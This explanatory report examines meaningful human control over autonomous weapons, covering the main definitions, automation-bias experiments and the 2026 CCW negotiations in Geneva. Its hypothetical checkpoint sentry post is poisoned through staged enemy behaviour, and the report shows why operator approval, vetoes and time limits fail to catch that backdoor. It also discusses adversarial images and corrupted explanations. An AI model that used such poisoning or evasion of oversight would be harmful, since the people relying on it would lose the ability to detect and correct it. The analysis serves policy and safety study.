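- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

One attack may involve several targets, but Article 36 argued that control stops being meaningful if a weapon goes on to further attacks that each need their own assessment. Others soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. A general who can recall a weapon has control over the system but may know nothing about any particular strike.

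Article 36 (2016) later reduced the idea to two premises: that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

### What campaigners and the Red Cross ask for

In the 2016 paper, Article 36 asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely judgement with a chance to intervene, and a system of accountability. It also explained that the longer a weapon operates and the more ground it covers, the more people and vehicles may unexpectedly enter its path. The commander's aims may change too. A large stretch of sea may still be easier to predict than a small area on land.

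Campaigners also want users to have a functional understanding of the weapon, which Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls a key component of meaningful human control. Article 36 says this means knowing what will trigger a strike in the place where the weapon is used. A soldier can learn that a Harpy attacks radar transmitters, but it is much harder to know what will trigger a learned recogniser.

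Article 36 also supports a cap on the number of engagements and a rule in the Geneva draft against weapons changing their own mission parameters without human judgement. That rule might cover a sentry post that updates the speed it treats as normal after every vehicle, depending on whether a learned threshold counts as a mission parameter.

The ICRC's 2021 position would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022, *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*). It would allow others within limits on targets, duration, area and scale, if people supervised them and could switch them off. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* is stricter, arguing that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control over individual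 attacks.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on theories of moral responsibility and concluded that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. For example, it would register children at the target if, and only if, they were there. The condition covers situations that could have happened as well as those that did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave correct answers because most of the wolves stood in snow, but it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

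The sentry post at the imaginary checkpoint had the same fault after three months of rehearsals. It correctly classified the fast pickup as harmless every morning, but it would have done the same if the driver had been attacking. The post could no longer tell an attack from a rehearsal, even though it had not yet made an error.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. A weapon can fail this condition if no one person has both kinds of understanding. The programmers may know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders may accept responsibility but overestimate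 the weapon.

If a weapon has been poisoned, its programmers may not know about the fault either. Whether they were "in a position to understand" it depends on whether a reasonable test would have exposed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail the tracing condition to a person under psychological manipulation, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than their own. A weapon with a backdoor fits this description well, because it responds reliably to what the enemy wants.

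Their account doesn't require an operator at the moment of attack, whereas critics such as Peter Asaro want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda that careful planning can in principle provide control, but they doubt that commanders can yet plan well enough. A commander would have to assess, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, the presence of civilians, whether staff could switch it off in time and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. Staged behaviour makes this assessment even harder, because it leaves no sign of tampering.

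### What each version allows

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than "meaningful human control". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the judgement may come entirely before launch. Article 36 prefers "meaningful" partly because that word sets a standard that doesn't change with the context.

The table applies the versions to four cases. The Harvard clinic's ban would probably rule out the first, second and fourth.

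| Case | Article 36 and the ICRC | Tracking and tracing | "Appropriate" judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon hunts radars in a small area for an hour | Allowed within limits | Allowed if someone understands it well enough | Allowed |
| A sentry post fires at people by itself | Forbidden | Possible in principle | Possible if commanders judge it appropriate |
| An officer approves targets in seconds without understanding the software | Not meaningful control | Fails unless someone else meets the tracing condition | Depends on what counts as judgement |
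| A weapon searches a whole region for weeks | Forbidden | Possible in principle | Possible if commanders judge it appropriate |

An army could therefore satisfy one version of meaningful human control and violate another with the same weapon. Tracking is the only condition that directly requires the recogniser to be right for the right reasons, but it's the hardest to verify. Limits on time and area are much easier to check, but they don't show whether the recogniser works.

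### Three arrangements at the checkpoint

Suppose an enemy has taught the post two errors. It treats the fast pickup as routine, and it flags ambulances as hostile.

**An operator approves each target.** The operator's screen shows a dot on a map, the label "hostile" and a score of 0.95. Let *X* be what the vehicle really is, *D* what the display shows and *A* the operator's decision. If the operator has no other information,

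*P*(*A* | *D*, *X*) = *P*(*A* | *D*)

When vehicles look the same on the display, what they really are can't affect the operator's decision. Suppose 100 flagged vehicles have the same display, and 10 of them are ambulances. A cautious operator who rejects 20 of the 100 can't tell which ones are ambulances. Of the 80 strikes he approves, 8 on average are on ambulances, so the share of wrongful strikes is still 10 percent.

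With a live picture from a separate camera, the operator can catch some of these errors. If he recognises nine of the ten ambulances and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the hostile vehicles, he approves about 86 strikes, and only one hits an ambulance. Showing him the recogniser's own explanation wouldn't help in the same way, because whatever corrupted the label may also have corrupted the explanation.

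Even with the separate camera, the operator doesn't catch the pickup. The post never flags it, so nobody asks him for a decision. If he happens to be watching the road, he sees a truck that has stopped safely 90 times before.

**A supervisor can veto.** Under this arrangement, the post fires unless a supervisor stops it. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 100 metres in six seconds. If the supervisor needs four seconds to check an alert, he can deal with one ambulance but not with two that arrive together. An enemy could use decoys to keep him busy. An operator who runs out of time under the approval arrangement holds fire by default, but if the supervisor runs out of time here, the post fires and kills someone. The veto doesn't help against the pickup either, because the post isn't about to fire on it.

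**A commander sets limits beforehand.** Suppose *c* civilian vehicles pass each hour, the weapon is active for *t* hours and it wrongly matches a share *e* of them. The expected number of wrongful strikes is

*c* × *t* × *e*

If 40 civilian vehicles pass each hour and the weapon's error rate *e* is 5 percent, the expected number of wrongful attacks over 24 hours is 48. On a closed road where one civilian strays past each hour, the expected number over two hours is 0.1. The commander can therefore reduce the harm by restricting where and for how long the weapon operates, without knowing *e* or suspecting a fault. A cap of two shots also limits the damage from a backdoor that raises *e* to 100 percent.

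Limiting the weapon to one kind of target, such as armoured vehicles, is less reliable than limiting its operating time or area. A clock enforces the time limit and a navigation system enforces the area limit, although an enemy may be able to jam or fake the navigation signal. The target limit depends on the recogniser itself, so if an enemy has taught it to label ambulances as armoured vehicles, the limit allows the weapon to attack them. The restriction would work better if a separate sensor enforced it, for instance one that measured a vehicle's weight.

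| Arrangement | Ambulance flagged as hostile | Pickup treated as routine |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from the system's display | Not caught | Never reaches the operator |
| Approval with a separate live picture | Usually caught | Never reaches the operator |
| Veto within seconds | Caught if the supervisor sees the vehicle and has time | Nothing to veto |
| Limits on time and area | Not caught, but arises less often | Not caught |

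None of these arrangements catches the pickup, so the army would still need to test the post with mock attacks. An army that uses human control only to prevent wrongful strikes could leave its base open to attack.

### From adversarial examples to stricter control

Amoroso and colleagues argue that deliberate deception is a reason for stricter human control. They share the common view that all weapons should be under meaningful human control, and add that the control required depends on how the technology can fail. By making small changes to pictures, researchers have caused classifiers to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign, and an AI system read it as a 30 mph speed limit.

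A person would not mistake a bus for an ostrich because of such changes, so Amoroso and colleagues want people to act as a "fail-safe". Even if autonomous weapons someday made fewer errors than soldiers on average, some of their errors might be disasters that any soldier would have avoided. Amoroso and colleagues also argue that these weaknesses come from how deep learning works, so nobody can simply patch them. They therefore recommend a high bar for human control as a precaution. They make an exception for purely defensive systems that shoot at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which people can't match for speed.

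The argument works well for altered images if the person sees the bus, but badly if the person sees only the word "ostrich" or if the enemy's behaviour would fool a person too. Amoroso and colleagues recognise part of this problem. If armies turned weapons that target people into systems that only advise, an enemy could still corrupt the advice.

An enemy might also attack the explanations. In one experiment, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still recognised the truck, but its explanation module attributed the answer entirely to the cloudy sky. An operator who relied on such explanations might reject a correct target, or accept a wrong one because the explanation looked good.

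Deception also complicates the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, because a weapon that is predictable in testing may become unpredictable once an enemy interferes. Amoroso and colleagues would add a duty to make best efforts to guard against such attacks. They also support a proposal for weapons to record each engagement securely, so that an international body could check whether operators had really been involved. When an operator approves an engagement, the record would need to include what he could see, since a log of button presses wouldn't show whether he had any independent evidence.

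### The Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive reliance on a machine's output. People may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The standard military example is the American Patriot air defence system.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the battery's crew had not trained to spot false alarms. The battery also lacked the communications links that would have shown its crew more of the airspace. On 2 April, a Patriot hit an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel later reported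 that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

No enemy had corrupted the Patriot, but the crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position as an operator who has only the display. More scepticism might have helped, but without other information they had little basis for telling a false track from a real one. Better training could have encouraged that scepticism, and better communications could have supplied the missing information.

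### Lavender

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises reports that Israeli officers approved the output of Lavender, an AI targeting system, in as little as twenty seconds. The officers reportedly checked mainly that the person was male and did not examine how the system had classified him. If these reports are accurate, the officers' approval could not have caught a corrupted classification.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. If they are right, Lavender is evidence of how much error commanders would tolerate rather than of over-trust among the people who approved targets. The public evidence doesn't settle which account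 is correct.

Human approval can also become a weaker check when there are many targets. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the example of human analysts who find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces fifty a day. One officer reviewing all fifty in an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes for each. Shereshevsky worries that armies may then attack many more lawful targets than before, but the larger number also leaves less time to notice an unlawful one.

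### What experiments have found

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

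In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For only the trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion, or excessive distrust. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include many trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues describe counting only advice that contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce about 524 trials with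 advice of either kind, and the analysis contains 516.

The cadets' result is encouraging for armies that train their officers well, but it comes from a 12-minute survey in which nobody was in danger. The participants also had the aircraft in front of them, an independent view that an operator with only a map and a label lacks. The survey couldn't measure failures to act when a system raises no alarm, which is the error the armed group with the pickup relies on.

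Experienced soldiers may be sceptical of these systems too. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of a real targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky, who ran the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was largest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detail. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

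Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got a different result in simulated decisions about enemies and civilians. Their participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. The task's considerable uncertainty may explain part of the difference, because people who can't check an answer have more reason to defer to a person or machine that appears confident.

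A good record can make over-trust worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In their own study, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had been through extensive testing, compared with 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the tests are good, but a weapon with a backdoor passes ordinary tests, so soldiers would trust it more as well.

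A faulty system may still influence people after it is removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people relied too much on a biased AI. Some continued to make its errors when they later worked without it. Soldiers who had worked with a corrupted post for months might likewise keep waving fast pickups through after the army switched it off.

### Objections to human control

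Some critics consider "meaningful" too vague for a legal rule. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague until states define the control they have in mind, and that the word was always meant to start that discussion. This is a fair defence of the word, but a treaty that used it would still need to define it. Otherwise, a government could claim that an operator who is shown a label and given a button provides meaningful control. A useful definition would state what independent information the operator needs and what happens if the operator doesn't respond in time.

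Another objection, strongest in air defence, is that people are too slow. Elsewhere, commanders can keep some control by limiting the weapon's time, area and number of shots before it starts. An army can also program a weapon to hold fire unless someone has approved the strike. The weapon will miss some targets as a result, and an enemy may exploit the delay, but a few seconds' wait may be acceptable at a checkpoint with a solid barrier.

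People also make terrible mistakes without being misled by a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

However, a person who is less accurate than the machine can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a recogniser wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles, a soldier wrongly flags 10 percent, and the weapon fires only if both flag the vehicle. It fires at 0.2 percent of civilian vehicles if their errors are independent, but at 2 percent if the soldier just copies the display. The extra check also lets more attackers through. If each recognises 90 percent of real attackers, again independently, both recognise only 81 percent.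 An enemy would also try to make the soldier and the recogniser err together. A pickup that stops every morning, for example, may lead both to classify it as harmless.

Article 36 also replies that the law of armed conflict places its duties on people, who must judge each attack in the circumstances at the time, and that a machine matching heat patterns isn't applying the law, however accurate it is. This argument supports keeping a person responsible even for a weapon that outperforms soldiers, but that person may not notice when an enemy has corrupted the weapon.

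## What states have agreed and refused in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. By the end of 2026 they had agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons and some principles for their use, but not on binding rules.

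### From the first meetings to the 2023 mandate

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. The first such meeting took place in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all of them. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which confirmed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

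At the 2021 review conference, which the parties hold every five years, many of them wanted to start work on binding limits, but Russia, the United States and others resisted. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that Russia didn't want to commit itself in advance, while the American delegation preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what existing law requires. The conference sent the subject back to the experts.

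In November 2023 the parties gave the group the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The elements are points that a future agreement might contain, and "instrument" could mean a treaty or a political declaration. This wording let states draft rules together without first agreeing whether the rules would bind them.

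The mandate was the group's first to run for three years, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch briefing from Netherlands and You. The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, but it needed until September 2026.

### The rolling text and its two tiers

In 2024, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text", a single draft that he kept revising as delegations commented on it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, he said there had been 30 days of formal negotiation over three years and many informal consultations, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

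The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 takes a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The first tier would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as inherently indiscriminate ones, and any use in which a weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". Under the second tier, users of all other autonomous weapons should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time.

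Most of the first tier repeats existing law, which already prohibits weapons that are incapable of lawful use. The ban on effects that users can't anticipate would matter more for a weapon that learns. If an army let its sentry post learn from traffic that an enemy could join, it would find it hard to claim that it had anticipated the post's behaviour. But it could make that claim in good faith if the post had passed every test and the army didn't suspect that anyone had staged behaviour for the post to learn from.

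The Red Cross wants a wider first tier. In a working paper for the group's last session, ICRC (2026) repeats its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and proposes restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A barn becomes a lawful target only while soldiers use it, and they may have left by the time an autonomous weapon strikes. The group adopted neither proposal in its December draft, which restricts weapons to "military objects" without adding "by nature".

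### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase the United States had objected to in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that the term was new, that IHL didn't require it and that states understood it differently. It also opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package".

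In the group's final week, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records why the word order mattered to delegations. Israel said that the old phrase could lead people to read it as a demand for continuous control over a weapon in operation. In its view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan a mission or switch it on.

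Britain supported the change for a different reason. It argued that an army needs to control the machine itself and the conditions in which it operates, in addition to having controls exercised by people. Portugal objected that control had to be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the draft specified that people exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that another part of the same paragraph, which allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", could let human involvement become remote or procedural.

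The ICRC took a position between these views. It said that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in each specific attack. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds.

The group adopted the new word order, although Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended attaching "human" to both words. Because "human" now describes only the judgement, it is easier to defend an arrangement with no one watching. The designer of the sentry post could describe an automatic cap of two shots as control, and the commander's decision to switch the post on as human judgement. Such a cap does limit harm, as earlier examples showed, but neither measure would reveal that the post had learned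 to ignore fast pickups.

### What the final report left out

The group officially adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September 2026, but the meeting actually finished early on 5 September. The group had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

Human Rights Watch (2026) lists several deletions and blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support. The chair made other changes to try to reach a compromise. The table compares the December draft with what delegates and Human Rights Watch reported about the final text.

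| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | No reference |
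| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if a weapon can't be used lawfully | The chair removed the paragraph |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
| Changes people make to a weapon | States should review those with a significant impact | Left for later talks, according to France and the United States |

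The chair's own summary of the point in the second row is slightly broader than Human Rights Watch's. He told the preparatory meeting that control and human judgement must ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which can include more than IHL. The difference matters because states such as Bangladesh wanted human rights law and the rules on state responsibility to apply as well, while Israel wanted to exclude obligations from outside IHL.

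A United Nations transcript of 3 September records the chair's explanation for deleting the paragraph on manufacture. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties states already had, so he removed the paragraph and suggested that states could take it up in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it.

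It is less clear whether the clause on mission changes survived. On the last evening, Türkiye said that a paragraph about mission parameters didn't preclude autonomous functions within limits a person had already authorised. A few days later, France told the preparatory meeting that limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters were among the elements still missing. The clause therefore seems to have been removed, or to have lost most of its content, in the final hours.

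Human Rights Watch also reports that the group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft doesn't contain these words, so they must have been added during 2026 and removed before adoption. As late as 3 September, Armenia welcomed safeguards on reliability in the revised draft.

All four words would be useful in a rule about learned weapons, but they wouldn't solve the problem of staged behaviour. A post that has learned from staged recordings to ignore fast pickups does so reliably, and a tester who used only those recordings could predict what it would do. Traceability would help no more than provenance records do, because the recordings are genuine even though the behaviour in them was staged.

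The group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States called a significant advance. According to a United Nations transcript of the last evening, the chair stressed that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. A system falls under the description if people give it a category of targets, such as armoured vehicles, and it determines which ones to attack. The chair distinguished such a category from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified themselves.

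That distinction could matter in cases like the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. If the people who launched the drones treated the tanks there as one specific group, a government might argue that the drones weren't autonomous weapons. If the drones instead had a general category of "propane tank" and selected targets from whatever matched it, they would count as autonomous weapons under the chair's explanation.

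### What the texts offer on weapons that learn

The December draft mentions machine learning once, where it says that states should ensure a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This addresses learning in the field more directly than anything else in the draft, but the terms "significantly" and "human intervention" leave gaps.

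Suppose the sentry post estimates normal speed at 20 km/h and gives each new vehicle a weight of 2 percent, as in the earlier example. A staged vehicle at 60 km/h raises the estimate by only 0.8 km/h, too little to be called significant. But after 35 such vehicles in a row, the estimate is about 40 km/h. A useful rule would have to limit the total change since the last review, not just each step.

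Periodic retraining would satisfy the clause because developers approve each version, but their approval doesn't help if the model learned from three months of staged visits. Under the draft, states would also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or what effects it has. This should cover many retrained models, but developers may not realise that an update has changed anything important. The September report deferred the question of when and how to review modified systems.

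The draft calls on states to prevent and reduce "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". A broad reading would include bias that an enemy introduced, since the army that owns the weapon didn't intend it. But the clause seems aimed at accidental flaws, such as too few pictures of civilian vehicles. Developers could correct that flaw by adding more ordinary traffic to the training data, without removing any of the pickups an enemy had staged.

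Outside experts might spot something the developers had missed, but the talks gave them no right to see the training data. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data sets. A state has good reason to withhold its training data, because an enemy who had it could search for situations the data doesn't cover. But other governments then have to take the state's assurances on trust.

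The draft also calls for testing, including "realistic simulations" of how soldiers would use the weapon. It doesn't mention mock attacks, which are a better way to expose what a weapon has learned from staged behaviour.

The closest the group has come to protection against interference is one of the 2019 guiding principles. Under it, states should consider safeguards such as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing" when they develop or acquire these weapons. Data spoofing means feeding a system false data. A driver who really approaches at 60 km/h and then stops is neither hacking nor supplying false data, so the principle doesn't clearly apply to him.

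The December draft doesn't repeat that safeguard, and no clause in it refers to an enemy influencing what a weapon learns. The chair's summary of the September report doesn't mention the subject either, and France and the United States didn't include it among the gaps they named afterwards. A future agreement could address it with a fairly short rule requiring states to assess who can influence a weapon's training data and to test each new version against attacks those people could have rehearsed.

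### China's criterion

China had proposed a limit on learning years earlier. Its position papers of 2018 and 2022 listed five features, which the 2022 paper used to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Such a weapon is lethal, acts without any human control throughout its mission, can't be stopped once started and kills indiscriminately. The fifth feature is evolution, meaning that the weapon learns by itself through contact with its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expect.

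China presented the five features together. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, hardly any weapon qualifies, and a sentry post with an off switch would escape the ban however much it learned. No army is likely to want a weapon that it can't stop and that kills indiscriminately, so China and other military powers would give up very little under a ban this narrow.

Taken alone, the evolution criterion comes much closer to describing weapons that learn from observed behaviour than most of the Geneva drafts do. It would still miss the checkpoint case in two ways. A checkpoint system that keeps learning may lose an ability, such as recognising an attack, without gaining any new function. A frozen model doesn't evolve once it is in use, even if an enemy corrupted its training data.

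At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, China welcomed the group's report and supported continuing to develop rules within the convention. It asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone but didn't mention evolution.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Pressure for negotiations had grown as the group's mandate ran out. Forty-two states called for them in September 2025, at a session covered in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76 after the September session, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or about 55 percent. But decisions require consensus, so a single party can block negotiations.

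Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a proposal to begin negotiations on binding rules. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, but the chair had told Reuters in March that states would realistically miss this deadline, as ThePrint reported.

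The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV also describes Russia as the main obstacle during the week, although activists accused the United States of blocking stronger language as well.

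The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. States therefore postponed a question they had also left open in 2023.

The new mandate is still worded more strongly than the old one, because the group now has to turn the elements into an instrument rather than just list them. The UN General Assembly also used "elaborate" in 2019 when it set up a committee to write a cybercrime treaty, so the word isn't necessarily weak. But that committee was told to produce a convention, while the GGE may end up with a voluntary declaration or nothing.

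People reacted differently to the decision depending on which part they emphasised. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine-learning researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had thought it was enough "to just talk about the issue" while people used the weapons to commit atrocities.

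Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules. Nakamitsu said she was disappointed by this, given the growing number of conflicts and civilian casualties. A new protocol would depend on the same conference procedures.

### Why the camps disagree

Governments that want a treaty argue that general principles leave too much open. Austria warned the preparatory meeting against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and said another round of discussion wouldn't settle the remaining questions. The UN human rights office doubts whether machines can make the assessments the law requires. It also warned that weapons targeting people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibited them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

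Russia answers that existing law applies in full. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that these weapons could reduce harm by performing better under IHL. It accepts that people must control them, but wants each state to decide how.

The United States took a less absolute position in September. It wanted more work on how existing rules apply and on when states should review modified systems. It proposed a multi-year mandate, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges among states about their practice. India also favoured longer deliberation. It warned against stigmatising new technologies and pointed out that states face different security conditions. Türkiye said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

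Several other countries stood between the camps. France said the new mandate could be for negotiations, but it was ready to accept less. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments, and said that merely extending the old mandate would be inadequate. Britain wanted a way forward that had broad support and would preserve the group's consensus. Japan and South Korea stressed the value of the major powers taking part.

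Russia and Austria disagree largely about whether existing law is clear enough. The law on deception is unclear, since lawyers disagree about whether deceiving a machine, rather than a person, can be perfidy, and about who is responsible for a strike that an enemy caused. This supports new guidance but not necessarily a treaty, because a voluntary text could recommend reviews and mock attacks just as precisely. The advantage of a treaty is that a government couldn't drop those duties as soon as they became inconvenient, which also gives military powers a reason to refuse one.

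Opponents also have a practical concern that rules written for image classifiers may fit later systems badly, because the technology changes quickly. Rules about people's duties would remain useful longer than rules about particular models. For instance, a duty to find out who can influence a weapon's data would apply to any system that learns.

### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can stop a resolution there. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second, in 2024, arranged consultations in New York. In the third, resolution 80/57 of 2025, the Assembly welcomed the Geneva group's work, reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that can't comply with IHL, and warned that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and spread to non-state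 groups.

Support has been large and fairly constant. In the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 164 states voted for the 2023 draft, 161 for the 2024 draft and 156 for the 2025 draft. Anews reports that 163 supported the draft approved in October 2026. Russia voted against the first three, and the United States supported the first two but opposed the third.

These votes show that most governments want international action, but not that 163 would join a strict treaty. The resolutions aren't binding, so a state can vote for one without taking on any legal obligation. The ICRC describes the 2026 text as a call to negotiate an "instrument", which could still mean a voluntary agreement. Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, and that is probably a better estimate of how many would take part in treaty talks, though some might not accept the result.

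### Whether to negotiate a treaty elsewhere

After the failure in 2021, Stop Killer Robots called the CCW a dead end and argued for talks among willing states, who could then put pressure on the others. The campaign's model is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Canada and other governments negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but many other countries destroyed their stocks, and even some countries that had not joined largely stopped using the mines for years.

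Supporters can also point to Russia's use of the consensus rule in November 2024, when it refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting unless the others restricted the participation of observers. The meeting went ahead only informally, as Varella (2024) recounts in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Talks under the General Assembly would avoid this veto and admit the many UN members that haven't joined the convention. They could also cover police and border forces, whereas the CCW deals with armed conflict.

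Many states, including some that want binding rules, still prefer to keep the talks in Geneva. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the subject elsewhere, because separate forums might deepen divisions. India opposed parallel sets of rules. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, but its objection carries less weight because it has blocked progress in Geneva.

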